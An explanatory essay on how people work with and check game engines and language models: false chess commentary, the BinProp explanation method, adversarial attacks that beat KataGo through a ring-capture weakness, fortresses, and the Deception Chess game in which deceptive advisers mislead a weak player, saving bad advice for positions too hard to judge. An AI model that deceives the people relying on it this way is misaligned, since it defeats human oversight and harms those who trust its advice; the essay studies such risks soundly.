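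A draw rate of 98% doesn't prove that the person contributes nothing, because draws become more common whenever play improves. Fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, which The Spectator Australia attributes to modern players making far fewer mistakes. If perfect chess is a draw, a brilliant human idea can make an opponent's task harder without changing the result. The high draw rate does show that people can no longer add enough to beat another well-equipped player. To find out whether they add anything, organisers could match correspondence players against the same engines running unattended for the same time, and start from openings that favour one side, as TCEC does. If the players won more often than the engines with the better side and lost less often with the worse one, they would be contributing something.

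Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, offers chess as a source of hope for people who fear for their jobs, since players have lived with superhuman machines for decades. Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose a job to a machine, but he still supports the technology. Go records partly support this hope, because professionals now play openings better than any generation since 1950, without a machine's help during the game. Correspondence chess gives less reason to hope that learning from engines will keep people useful as the engines' partners.

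## Can language models explain an engine's moves in words?

The professionals who learned from engines had to work out most of the reasons behind the engines' moves for themselves. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes a 2026 interview in which Viswanathan Anand said that people can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write easily about chess but play it much worse than engines do. Several research groups have tried to combine the two, so that the engine finds the move and the language model explains it.

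### Fluent comments and false claims

A generated comment may be wrong about the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by splitting comments into small claims and having a language model check each one with chess software. According to one comment, moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. Only the first claim is true, because the queen doesn't attack b4 from there and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

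Across 325 moves, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong when it worked alone, and 9.2% when it could consult Stockfish and other chess tools. The true rates may be higher. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with most of its rejections, but none of them agreed with more than 57% of the claims it had accepted. The best model's comments covered only 58.3% of the ideas that experts had noted about the same moves.

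A language model's comments on chess moves can be fluent but wrong. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), five strong club players rated comments by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on scales from 0 to 1. They gave these comments 0.84 for fluency and 0.36 for correctness. Comments that people had posted on a chess forum got 0.62 for both.

A language model acting as judge often failed to penalize the errors those players noticed. Hebbar and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' automatic scoring system on 1,948 comments, 451 of which were mostly wrong. It rated a third of the mostly wrong comments as highly relevant. Among the comments GPT-5.4 wrote working alone, it gave high marks to 96.9% of the mostly wrong ones, the same share as for all of them. Beginners have the most use for such comments, but they may be no better than this judge at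 spotting the false ones.

A fluent false comment can therefore be worse than none. A player who sees only the engine's move knows that the explanation is missing and may look for one, but a player who wrongly believes that the queen attacks b4 has no reason to look and may plan the next few moves around a threat that doesn't exist. Comments can also make bad moves sound good. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 out of 100 at recognising bad moves without tools and 97.6 with them, on a scale that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Hebbar and colleagues didn't test how people play after reading false comments, so it isn't known how much harm the comments do.

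### True but useless

A comment can also be true without explaining why a move is good. To detect such comments, Press and Golubev (October 2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, turn each explanation into a short program that returns yes or no for any position. For a good explanation of why one move is better than another, the program should return yes for positions that follow the better move and no for those that follow the weaker one.

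Press and Golubev chose 100 positions from master games in which the best move gave an advantage of about a pawn and an alternative lost most of that advantage. Stockfish then played several continuations after each move, since the benefit of a move often appears only later. They showed the language model four of the resulting positions for each move and scored its explanation on 24 others.

Eight of the 24 are near misses. They follow the better move and share nearly all of a successful continuation, but in the last two half-moves the player plays a weaker move, the opponent replies and the advantage is lost. In one example, the better move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The explanation "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two sets of positions the model has seen, but the pawn is still on d6 in the near misses.

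| Positions | Right answer | Answer from "Black has a pawn on d6" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 after the better move, advantage kept | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| 8 after the weaker move | No | No | 100% |
| 8 near misses, advantage lost | No | Yes | 0% |

The score is the lowest of the three percentages, in this case 0. Averaging them would have given 67% to an explanation that gives no reason why Black or White stands better. Press and Golubev call such explanations brittle, and language models produce a lot of them. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, each scored 0 for an explanation they gave when asked for general chess concepts. Fable 5 offered "White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5" for one position, and Opus 5 observed that each side had a queen and at least one rook.

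### Collecting ideas that recur

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, builds a set of ideas before it explains any particular move. It starts from 100,000 positions in which the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 in which that player is clearly worse.

1. A language model proposes an idea as a yes-or-no program, for example "the player to move is ahead in material".
2. BinProp runs the program on all 200,000 positions. Being ahead in material holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.
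3. It keeps the idea if the gap is larger than one point. If the idea mostly repeats an earlier one, it keeps only whichever has the larger gap.
4. The language model sees the result and proposes another idea, up to 100 times.

To explain a move, BinProp multiplies each idea's gap by how well the idea fits the eight positions shown, then picks the three ideas with the highest products. Suppose the better move leaves material level. The idea of being ahead in material then has a fit of 0, so its product is 0 despite its large gap. An idea about pressure on the king with a gap of 0.10 and a fit of 0.75 has a product of 0.075, so it ranks higher.

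Press and Golubev tested eight language models, first by asking each one directly for explanations and then with BinProp.

| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |

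BinProp raised the models' average score from 0.079 to 0.235. All eight models improved, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain was within the margin of error. BinProp also raised every model's score in Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In draughts, seven of the eight improved, while Fable 5 fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

It is less clear which part of the method makes it work. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed each idea without seeing earlier proposals or results. Checking ideas against the eight displayed positions mattered much more. When BinProp ranked ideas by their gap alone, dropping this check cut Qwen3.5's score from 0.178 to 0.016.

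The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A program that tossed a coin for every position would be right about half the time in each group of eight, and the lowest of its three results would average about 0.35. That is higher than every score in the table, even though the program explains nothing. A real chess idea tends to hold in most of the continuations from one position or in few of them, so it probably scores either very low or fairly high, and the average doesn't show this split. A score of 0.296 therefore doesn't mean the explanations are 30% of the way to being right. Press and Golubev don't report a coin-toss baseline, which would have made this clear.

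Another of their experiments is better evidence that the score measures something about chess. They drew random sets of ten ideas and built a simple evaluation formula from each set, in which coin tosses would be no help. Formulas made from higher-scoring ideas agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

### What 15 masters preferred

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare the explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations of why one position was better. Both explanations came from the same language model, but only one was made with BinProp. The players chose the better explanation without knowing which was which, and they preferred BinProp's in 139 of 232 choices (59.9%).

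That is a weak preference. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. The rival explanations were also poor, since many were of the "queen on d1" kind. If BinProp's ideas were as useful to a master as their scores suggest, the masters should have preferred them much more clearly. The masters didn't agree much with each other. Two who answered the same question made the same choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. On questions where everyone agreed, BinProp's share rose to 74.6%, but only 71 choices remain and the interval still includes 50%.

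The masters may have partly judged the writing, whereas BinProp scores only the program. A script turns the program's answer into sentences, which GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrites to read better.

### Was it the engine's reason?

Press and Golubev say their score tests whether ideas generalise, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, and searches for descriptions that fit them. Such a description can be plausible, and even useful, without reflecting how Stockfish chose its moves.

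Suppose White is attacking the king and has a pawn on h6 in every successful continuation. The explanations "White is attacking the king" and "the pawn on h6 takes away the king's escape squares" will then get the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher could remove the pawn, leave the rest of the attack in place and see how much the engine's evaluation changes. If it drops sharply, the pawn was a large part of the reason for the original evaluation. If it hardly changes, the second explanation was plausible but did not account for the evaluation. The patching experiments on Leela applied a similar test inside the network.

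An explanation of why a move is good can easily be mistaken for an explanation of why the engine played it, as AlphaGo's move 37 shows. Press and Golubev applied BinProp to the move, a shoulder hit, and found three properties that held after it but not after KataGo's top three alternatives. These may be good reasons to play the move. But they don't show why AlphaGo played it, because BinProp had found the properties in positions that KataGo evaluated, and AlphaGo had no part in the analysis.

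The difference matters most when the engine is wrong. BinProp treats the engine's evaluation as true, so it would look for the advantages of a mistaken move just as it would for a good one. In the fortress that Stockfish rated as close to winning but couldn't win, BinProp might well have found true and sensible-looking reasons why White stood better. A faithful explanation could have pointed to the misjudgement, for instance by showing that Stockfish was counting extra material that White couldn't use.

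Faithful explanations were easier to produce when Stockfish used a handwritten formula, because a program could list which terms had changed and by how much. Today's networks have no such terms to list. Lomasov and colleagues also reported that human concepts become harder to find in the deeper layers of one network. If that finding holds, an explanation in ordinary chess language may only roughly match what the network computes.

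### Connecting the language model to the engine

Some researchers have tried to get closer to the engine's reasons by giving the language model information from inside the network. Kim and colleagues trained probes on Leela for concepts from Stockfish 8's formula, such as king safety. For each move, they measured which concepts had changed most and told GPT-4o to concentrate on those. The five players' rating for correctness was 0.60, compared with 0.43 when GPT-4o received only an engine's evaluation.

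The share of GPT-4o's comments that referred to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% to 20%, though the prompt also included a plain list of attacks on enemy pieces, which may explain part of the drop. The share that misjudged the move or position stayed at about a third. The comments also don't necessarily reflect how the network works, because a probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use.

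Press and Golubev ran this system on their own test with Fable 5 as the writer, and it scored 0.051. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Kim and colleagues designed the system to write comments for people, and Fable 5 had to convert each comment into a program before scoring.

In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (2026), Harini S I, Singh and colleagues measured what is lost when a language model receives an engine's output as text. They trained two versions of the same model, one given Leela's top moves and evaluations in writing and the other also given numbers from inside Leela's network. Twelve skilled players preferred the second version's commentary in 72.2% of 180 judgements. They rated it more accurate and, by a wider margin, more insightful, which suggests that text conveys what is happening on the board better than why a move is strong.

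Harini S I and colleagues call this loss "verbalization debt". Passing numbers directly avoids the loss between the engine and the language model, but the language model still has to use words to communicate with the reader. The players' preference also can't show that the commentary gave Leela's actual reasons.

A program that explains its own moves might avoid the problem, if the explanation helped to produce the move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes such a program, QUEEN, which joins a small language model to a Leela network. In training, QUEEN explains the position after each of three promising moves, and another language model combines these explanations into one for the original position, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives. QUEEN then learns to write the combined explanation directly. After seven rounds of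 training, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating in fast games on Lichess.

Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and attach an explanation afterwards. They looked at 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's in 538. That rules out simple copying, but it doesn't show that the explanation influenced the choice, because QUEEN could still choose its own move first and then justify it. A stricter test would change a claim in the middle of the explanation and check whether the final move changed too.

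QUEEN's explanations are fluent but weakest where a student most needs help. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but 2.76 for their use of concepts such as forks and outposts. QUEEN also plays worse chess than the Leela network inside it, so it mostly explains moves that a grandmaster could have found and offers little explanation of moves that only an engine would play.

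### Rules short enough to follow

Another approach skips fluent prose and looks for strategies a person can carry out. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people rules that a program had learned for a disguised version of noughts and crosses. They followed Donald Michie's standard that the most demanding kind of machine learning should measurably improve human performance.

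Their program learned to win in two moves by creating two "pairs" while the opponent has none. A pair is a line with two of the player's own marks and an empty third square, and the opponent can block only one. An earlier program's rule for the same kind of win did not use pairs. It called for a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor stop the player from winning on the next turn. Both rules are correct, but a player using the second has to search through the opponent's possible replies.

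People who received short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those who received overly complex rules did significantly worse. The rules were true, so even a correct and faithful explanation can do harm if it is too complex for people to use. These comparisons cover rules both inside and outside Michie's human window.

Similar work in chess hasn't got that far. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) turned seven patterns, such as forks and pins, into rules that suggest moves. The paper appeared online in October 2026, but its copyright line says 2022. The fork rule's moves were further from Stockfish's choices than random legal moves were, scoring 676 against 328 on a scale where higher numbers mean further away. The rule suggests a fork whenever one is possible, probably including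 many cases where the forking piece can be taken. Most of the rules came closer than random moves to the choices of Maia, a network that imitates human players, when it was set to beginner level.

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* also went online in October 2026, though it cites nothing later than 2023. In it, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) derived rules for choosing chess moves from 1,297 moves by beginners. Moves chosen by these rules resembled beginners' play more closely than random moves did. Neither paper tested whether people play better with the rules, and an engine's best ideas are unlikely to appear in either paper's rules.

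### Did anyone play better?

Cui and colleagues measured human play. For each of 30 puzzles from a chess manual, they collected Stockfish's best moves against up to three replies at each turn and had OpenAI's o3 model turn them into a written plan. Thirty university students solved puzzles without help, with the manual's explanation or with o3's plan. At each turn the opponent tried up to three replies, and the game continued with the one the student handled worst. The score was the chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play would have scored 0.722.

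| Help | Against the worst of up to three replies | Against the best reply only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Explanation from the manual | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Plan by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |

Both kinds of help improved the students' play. Against the harder opponent, o3's plan closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect play and the manual closed a third. Individual students' scores varied by about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the small difference between the plan and the manual. When the opponent played only the best reply, o3's plan did slightly better than the manual, perhaps because it described the main line well but prepared students less for other replies.

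The students could see the plan as they played, so the result shows that they could follow it, not that they learned anything for the next game. Cui and colleagues' tests with o3 as the player suggest that the most helpful part of a plan may be its concrete moves, which are also the least likely to carry over to other games. Giving o3 only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", left its score almost unchanged, at 0.611 compared with 0.622 without help. A full plan with concrete moves raised it to 0.813. A weaker language model gained from the names, but it gained about three times as much from the plan.

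## When a machine's move looks wrong, how likely is it to be wrong?

Explanations of engine moves are often missing or unreliable, so a person who thinks an engine has blundered usually has to judge the move without one they can trust. The engine is a far stronger player, which is a good reason to side with it. But its strength is an average over many games, and engines misplay some kinds of position, which people can find and even set up on purpose.

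### The argument for deferring

The case for siding with the engine comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. He calls an agent efficient, relative to you, if it never makes a mistake you could reliably predict. The idea comes from financial markets. Share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can tell beforehand which are too low, so someone who is sure a heavily traded share will rise 10% next month is probably mistaken.

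Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* applies the idea to chess. A spectator might have noticed that an engine from 1985 moved its queen too often. By 2015, engines had no such habits that an ordinary player could detect. If a 2015 engine makes a move that looks poor, the spectator should conclude that the move is better than it seems, or that their preferred move is worse.

The argument holds even if the engine makes mistakes, as long as the spectator can't pick them out. It also assumes that the engine is pursuing the goal by which the spectator judges it, but people who counted AlphaGo's points were judging it by a different goal. Whether the argument applies also depends on who is judging the moves, and that person must do so "without machine assistance", as Arbital puts it. Yudkowsky made an exception for grandmasters with hours to think, and he didn't believe that the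 engines of the time were efficient relative to humanity as a whole.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that an engine makes no mistakes you can predict because it is reliably better than you. A rating summarises results in the positions that usually arise in an engine's games. An engine could win 999 ordinary games out of 1,000 and still go wrong every time in some rare kind of position that a beginner handles correctly.

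### What an expert's objection is worth

Suppose an engine makes one error in every 1,000 moves. An expert objects to 95% of the errors, but also to 2% of the good moves. Now suppose an opponent learns to steer the game into positions where one in ten of the engine's moves is an error, while the expert still objects to the same percentages of errors and good moves.

| Out of 100,000 moves | Ordinary games | Steered games |
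|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10,000 |
| Errors the expert objects to (95%) | 95 | 9,500 |
| Good moves the expert objects to (2%) | 1,998 | 1,800 |
| Share of objections that are right | 95 / 2,093 = 4.5% | 9,500 / 11,300 = 84% |

In ordinary games the expert raises 21 false alarms for every real error, simply because there are so many good moves to be wrong about. The general rule is

odds of an error after the objection = odds before × (0.95 / 0.02)

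so an objection from this expert multiplies the odds by 47.5. It is more likely right than wrong once slightly more than 2% of the moves are errors. A weaker player's objection counts for much less. An amateur who objects to 60% of errors and 30% of good moves only doubles the odds, and would be right just 18% of the time even in the steered games.

These numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get because someone has to know which moves were errors. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) tested KataGo, the strongest Go engine anyone can download, on endgame puzzles for which another program can calculate the best moves exactly. Chess engines can be checked the same way in small endings, using tablebases. But an error rate measured in endings may not hold for the middle game, and an average doesn't show how often the engine would err against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

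### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Go players had used KataGo as a training partner and analyst since 2019, apparently without finding any way to beat it reliably. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. The program played against frozen copies of KataGo rather than against itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.

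The first such program exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind. A rule against early passing stopped this completely.

The second program found a more serious weakness, in how KataGo judges whether a group of stones can survive. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it, so this judgment is a basic skill, and KataGo is superb at it for ordinary groups. The program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some enemy stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically put its own winning chances above 99% for most of the game, until the estimate collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

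The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move (trips through the search tree), a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any person. But the program is bad at Go: *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. Since it loses to a novice, it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

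People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the program's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a popular Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a top professional beat practically any opponent.

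KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to an amateur, in Yudkowsky's sense, although it would beat that amateur in almost any ordinary game. An amateur who saw that the ring was in danger and objected to KataGo's next move would have been right, whatever the engine's evaluation. General playing strength is a poor guide to whose judgement to trust in such positions.

### Do people know something the engine doesn't?

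The rings are good evidence that H−M, the knowledge only people can represent, includes knowledge that decides games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, writing that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature "that amateur humans easily learn".

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. They found clear differences in a few parts of layer 26, so the network represents something about the ring. It may have the raw information but process it incorrectly. Either way, people have a usable idea here that KataGo lacks.

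KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research. Rings are rare in self-play, so the engine gets little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also come in an enormous number of variants, because the ring can be large or small, the stones inside it can be alive or dead, and each group can have more or fewer empty points around it. Most of these differences are minor to a person, but KataGo seems to need separate practice for many of them, which suggests that it has learned a collection of separate cases rather than the general concept people use.

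The same comment discusses a different weakness, which Tseng and colleagues discovered. KataGo sometimes needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, when a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This rule almost never matters, and Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the mistakes involving rings.

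### Can the weakness be repaired?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By the following May, the original attack had almost stopped working, winning none of 50 games against a KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after more training against repaired versions, the attacking program won again. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was a new engine built around a transformer, in case the attacks worked because the usual type of Go network concentrates on small areas of the board.

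| Engine | Visits per move | Games won by an opponent trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New engine with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that none of the repairs was enough, but it can't show whether KataGo has become steadily safer, because each row has a different attacker. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so all the versions in the table were playing far above human level when they lost.

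Each repair worked well against the attacks it was designed for, and new attacks became harder to find. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Later work is harder to compare. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) tested a network that mixed transformer layers with the usual kind. In games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacking program won 70.44% against a network with only the usual layers and 23.91% against the mixed one. This is a clear improvement, but nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and resisting an old attack has always been easier than resisting a new one. Both networks were also small and had learned from a million human games instead of self-play. The usual kind still failed,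 so training on human games doesn't seem to fix the weakness by itself, perhaps because rings are rare in those games too.

KataGo's training log lists much stronger networks from March and April 2026. The developers have since released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. AI Sensei sells analysis that uses these networks, and its article doesn't mention rings. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against the 2026 networks, so we don't know how robust they are. Given how earlier repairs fared, it would be surprising if they had no such weakness left.

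### Deference at the board

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and Shin had five hours a game. Shin won without relying on a trick with rings of stones. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board and left less room for a comeback. The third was mostly a quiet contest for territory, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from a Hong Kong newspaper.

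The Guangzhou report also describes strong players deferring to engines. When an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its own groups undefended, these players are almost certain that it has a follow-up ready, so they tend to avoid the fight even when the engine may have overreached.

In a handicap game this assumption is less safe than usual. Shin began the last game with a 99% chance of winning, according to the Hong Kong report. An engine that far behind may do best to gamble, so a move that looks like a bluff could well be one. It was still sensible for Shin to avoid fights, because he had a lead to protect. But the engine's reputation may have stopped him from punishing moves that he would have punished at once from a human opponent. Nobody seems to have checked the games for these missed chances.

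### Fortresses in chess

Engines also misjudge chess fortresses, like the one that Stockfish rated as close to winning but couldn't break into. People can often recognise a fortress by considering all the attacker's moves together. If every route for the attacker's king is closed, no pawn can advance and the bishop can't attack squares of the right colour, then no order of moves will break through. An engine searches individual lines, and at the end of each one the attacker is still ahead in material. The draw under the 50-move rule may be 100 half-moves away, too deep for the search to reach.

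*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an extreme case from an engine championship. Leela, defending a lost position against Stockfish, built a fortress and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions from one point in the game and evaluated it at +7, normally an easy win. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to a large network of the kind Leela uses. The network assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that draws, and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%.

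So Stockfish could not judge fortresses at the time, but it is possible for a machine to do so. The rings are different, because Go engines from several independent teams misjudge them.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) lists further chess positions that cause engines trouble. In one, Black is about to be checkmated but has many ways to delay it. A person can see that none of the delays will help, but most engines struggle because they have to work through them. People chose these positions because engines fail on them, which raises the error rate just as a hostile opponent would. Someone who sees an odd evaluation in such a collection therefore has reason to give their own judgement much more weight than in an ordinary game.

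Current engines probably misjudge fortresses less often. According to Stockfish's developers, version 18 evaluates them "significantly better than previous versions", partly because it adjusts its evaluations to patterns that turn up during the search. The release notes for Stockfish 19 don't mention fortresses. Nobody seems to have independently tested either version on a large set of fortresses, so it isn't clear how many they still get wrong.

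### Telling an error from a deep move

The rings and fortresses, like many brilliant moves, look strange because the engine's evaluation disagrees with a person's. Strangeness alone is therefore not evidence of either depth or error. The person needs more information, and the available checks differ in what they can detect.

A second engine can help a great deal. Suppose the expert in the ordinary games checks every objection with one, and it confirms 90% of the real errors and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves about 86 real errors and 100 false alarms, so a confirmed objection is right 46% of the time instead of 4.5%. But this works only if the two engines make different mistakes. If the second has the same blind spot and confirms only 5% of the real errors, the same rate as for false alarms, its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. In the steered games, 84% of the moves it cleared would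 still be errors.

It is hard to tell from their names whether two programs are independent. People have used rings to beat the Go engines Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai as well as KataGo, probably because all five learned in much the same way. In chess, Leela and Stockfish were good checks on each other because they were built so differently. Their agreement is weaker evidence now that Stockfish's network learns from positions that Leela has scored.

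The easiest check is to let the engine search for longer. If it then chooses a different move, the original was probably a mistake, but choosing the same move again is weaker evidence that the move is sound than it might seem. Wang and colleagues let KataGo search 10 million positions a move, which is over 2,000 times the usual setting in their tests and takes a good home computer more than an hour. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

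Playing the line out takes more effort, but it can show whether the move was wrong because the result appears on the board. It can also correct the engine. A recent version of KataGo has an experimental option for users who step forward through a line until the engine finds a good move it had missed. When they step back, the engine is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. With the rings, users may have to go almost to the capture before anything changes.

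The person should also choose the critical moves, because an engine that plays both sides won't attack a weakness it doesn't detect. In a fortress, the person or another engine should instead defend, while the engine that evaluates the position as winning tries to win it. If the 50-move limit runs out, the game is a draw, even if that engine's evaluation is still +7.

A concrete refutation is also better evidence that a move is wrong than a feeling that the move is ugly. Someone can check the claim "This whole group dies if Black plays here" by playing the move and seeing whether the group dies. Pelrine could point to the stones he was going to capture, while many commentators who objected to AlphaGo's moves had only a sense that players don't do such things.

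## What carries over to other machine work that people must check?

Researchers could expose KataGo's weakness with rings because they could play thousands of games against it, see who won each one and lose nothing when an attack failed. Little other machine work can be tested this way. Go and chess have fixed rules, every game ends in a result that nobody can dispute, usually within hours, and a bad move harms no one. A person who doubts an engine can check it against a second engine or start again from the same position.

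Even in games, the result reflects the whole game and can leave single moves in doubt, as it did with AlphaGo's move 58 in the last game against Lee Sedol. People who have to check proofs, programs and plans also lack some of the other advantages that people studying games have.

### When an adviser may be lying

A chess engine does not try to mislead the person who uses it, but other machines might. Members of the forum LessWrong therefore used an idea of Yudkowsky's to devise a game in which a weak player depends on advice from stronger players, some of whom want the weak player to lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. The weak player, Alex A, faced Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com, with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Somebody else assigned the advisers' roles at random and told the advisers privately.

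Taking a vote does not help, because the two deceptive advisers can agree on a bad move. Spotting most of the lies is not enough either, because a single blunder can lose the game. If the player rejects 90% of harmful recommendations and receives 20 of them during a game, the chance of rejecting all 20 is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A clever liar would also give good advice most of the time and save the bad move for a position too complicated for the player to judge.

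One game can't show how much harm the lies do, since a weak player may also lose by misusing good advice. To separate the two causes, the organisers would need many games, including some with three honest advisers and some with none.

Honest advisers still have to give advice that people can use. In 2020 Devleena Das and Sonia Chernova ran a chess study over several days to test whether giving people reasons helps. Their program based its reasons on how the engine scores positions. People given these reasons played significantly better than people in two comparison conditions. But the advice was generally good, as it was in the experiment with plans by OpenAI's o3, so anyone who believed all of it would have done well. A harder test would include bad moves with equally fluent reasons and count how often people followed them.

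People can also try to guide a stronger machine by training it on their own judgements. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this with language models from the GPT-4 family, using a small model in place of people. They trained the small model on chess puzzles, had it label new puzzles with its often mistaken answers, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured how much of the possible improvement over the small model the larger one achieved. For example, if the small model solves 50% of the puzzles, a large model trained on correct answers solves 90%, and one trained on the small model's labels solves 66%, the improvement is 16 of a possible 40 points, or 40%.

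With the smallest supervisors, the larger models recovered almost none of the performance gap. When supervisor and student were close in size, they could recover more than 40% of it. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap in chess, the opposite of the result in language tasks. Working up through models of intermediate size helped. These models are now long out of date, and people make different mistakes from small language models. Burns and colleagues also had the right answers to the puzzles, so they could see when the student had copied its supervisor's errors, which someone supervising a machine on an unsolved problem can't do.

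### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics separates checking from understanding more clearly than chess does, because a computer can confirm a proof that no person has read. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to software such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker.

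1. Definition: a whole number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k.
2. Theorem: the sum of two even numbers is even.
3. Proof: if a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m).

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, confirms that the proof follows from the definition and the rules of arithmetic. If the definition of an even number, n = k + k, let k be a fraction, 3 would count as even because 3 = 1.5 + 1.5. Lean would then correctly accept a proof that every whole number is even, and anyone who read only that claim, taking "even" in its usual sense, would believe something false. So a person can skip the proof but has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on.

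A person also has to make sure that the proof went through the checker. Lean has a placeholder, *sorry*, that lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can add assumptions of their own. Both are easy to detect, but errors in the kernel are harder to find. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it in July 2026, and Lean accepted it. Three days later another programmer reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

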